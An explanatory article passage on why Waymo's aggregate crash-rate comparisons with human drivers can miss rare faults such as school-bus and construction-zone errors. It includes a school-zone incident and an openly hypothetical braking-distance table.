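A single bad release is harder to see. If a release no safer than a human driver ran in Waymo's whole fleet for four weeks, or 16 million miles, it would cause between three and four serious crashes, and the headline figure would fall from 95% to about 89%. Waymo's staff would notice long before the four weeks were over, because the fleet would have about 15 injury crashes a week instead of about three. Within a week or two, a fleet this large can expose a release that is less safe overall, but not a fault that appears only beside a school bus or on a flooded road.

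### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo has argued that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at a higher speed.

This may well be true, but if the imaginary driver starts at the Waymo car's speed, as NIEON does, the comparison doesn't show whether that speed was sensible. In an example with invented figures, a child runs out 20 feet ahead, and each car brakes at 7 metres per second squared once it responds.

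| | Speed when the child appears | Response time | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | 20 mph | 0.2 seconds | 10 mph |
| Attentive human at the same speed | 20 mph | 0.8 seconds | 20 mph |
| Attentive human who slowed down for the school | 10 mph | 0.8 seconds | Stops in time |

The driverless car does much better than the human driver in the middle row but worse than the one in the last row, even though that driver takes four times as long to react. Investigators therefore need to know both how quickly the car braked and whether it should have been going more slowly near a school.

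Crash rates can't show whether a pedestrian injury was unavoidable or came from a habit of driving too fast past schools, because one more injury hardly changes a comparison of seven with 93 either way.

### Faults that don't show up in the crash rate

Waymo says the school bus fault caused no collisions, so it did not affect the injury figures. The freeway construction zones in Phoenix did not affect them either, since the Arizona Daily Star found no related incident in the federal crash data.

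The average would look good even if such a fault had seriously injured people. If eight children had been seriously injured while crossing in front of school buses, Waymo's cars would have had 11 serious crashes instead of three, and the company could still have reported 81% fewer than human drivers.

The average is still probably the most useful number available to someone deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive across Phoenix on ordinary streets. But it combines all driving, and a regulator deciding whether the cars may pass schools or road workers needs the failure rate in those places. Calculating that rate requires the number of stopped buses and construction zones the cars have encountered, which Waymo's data page doesn't include.
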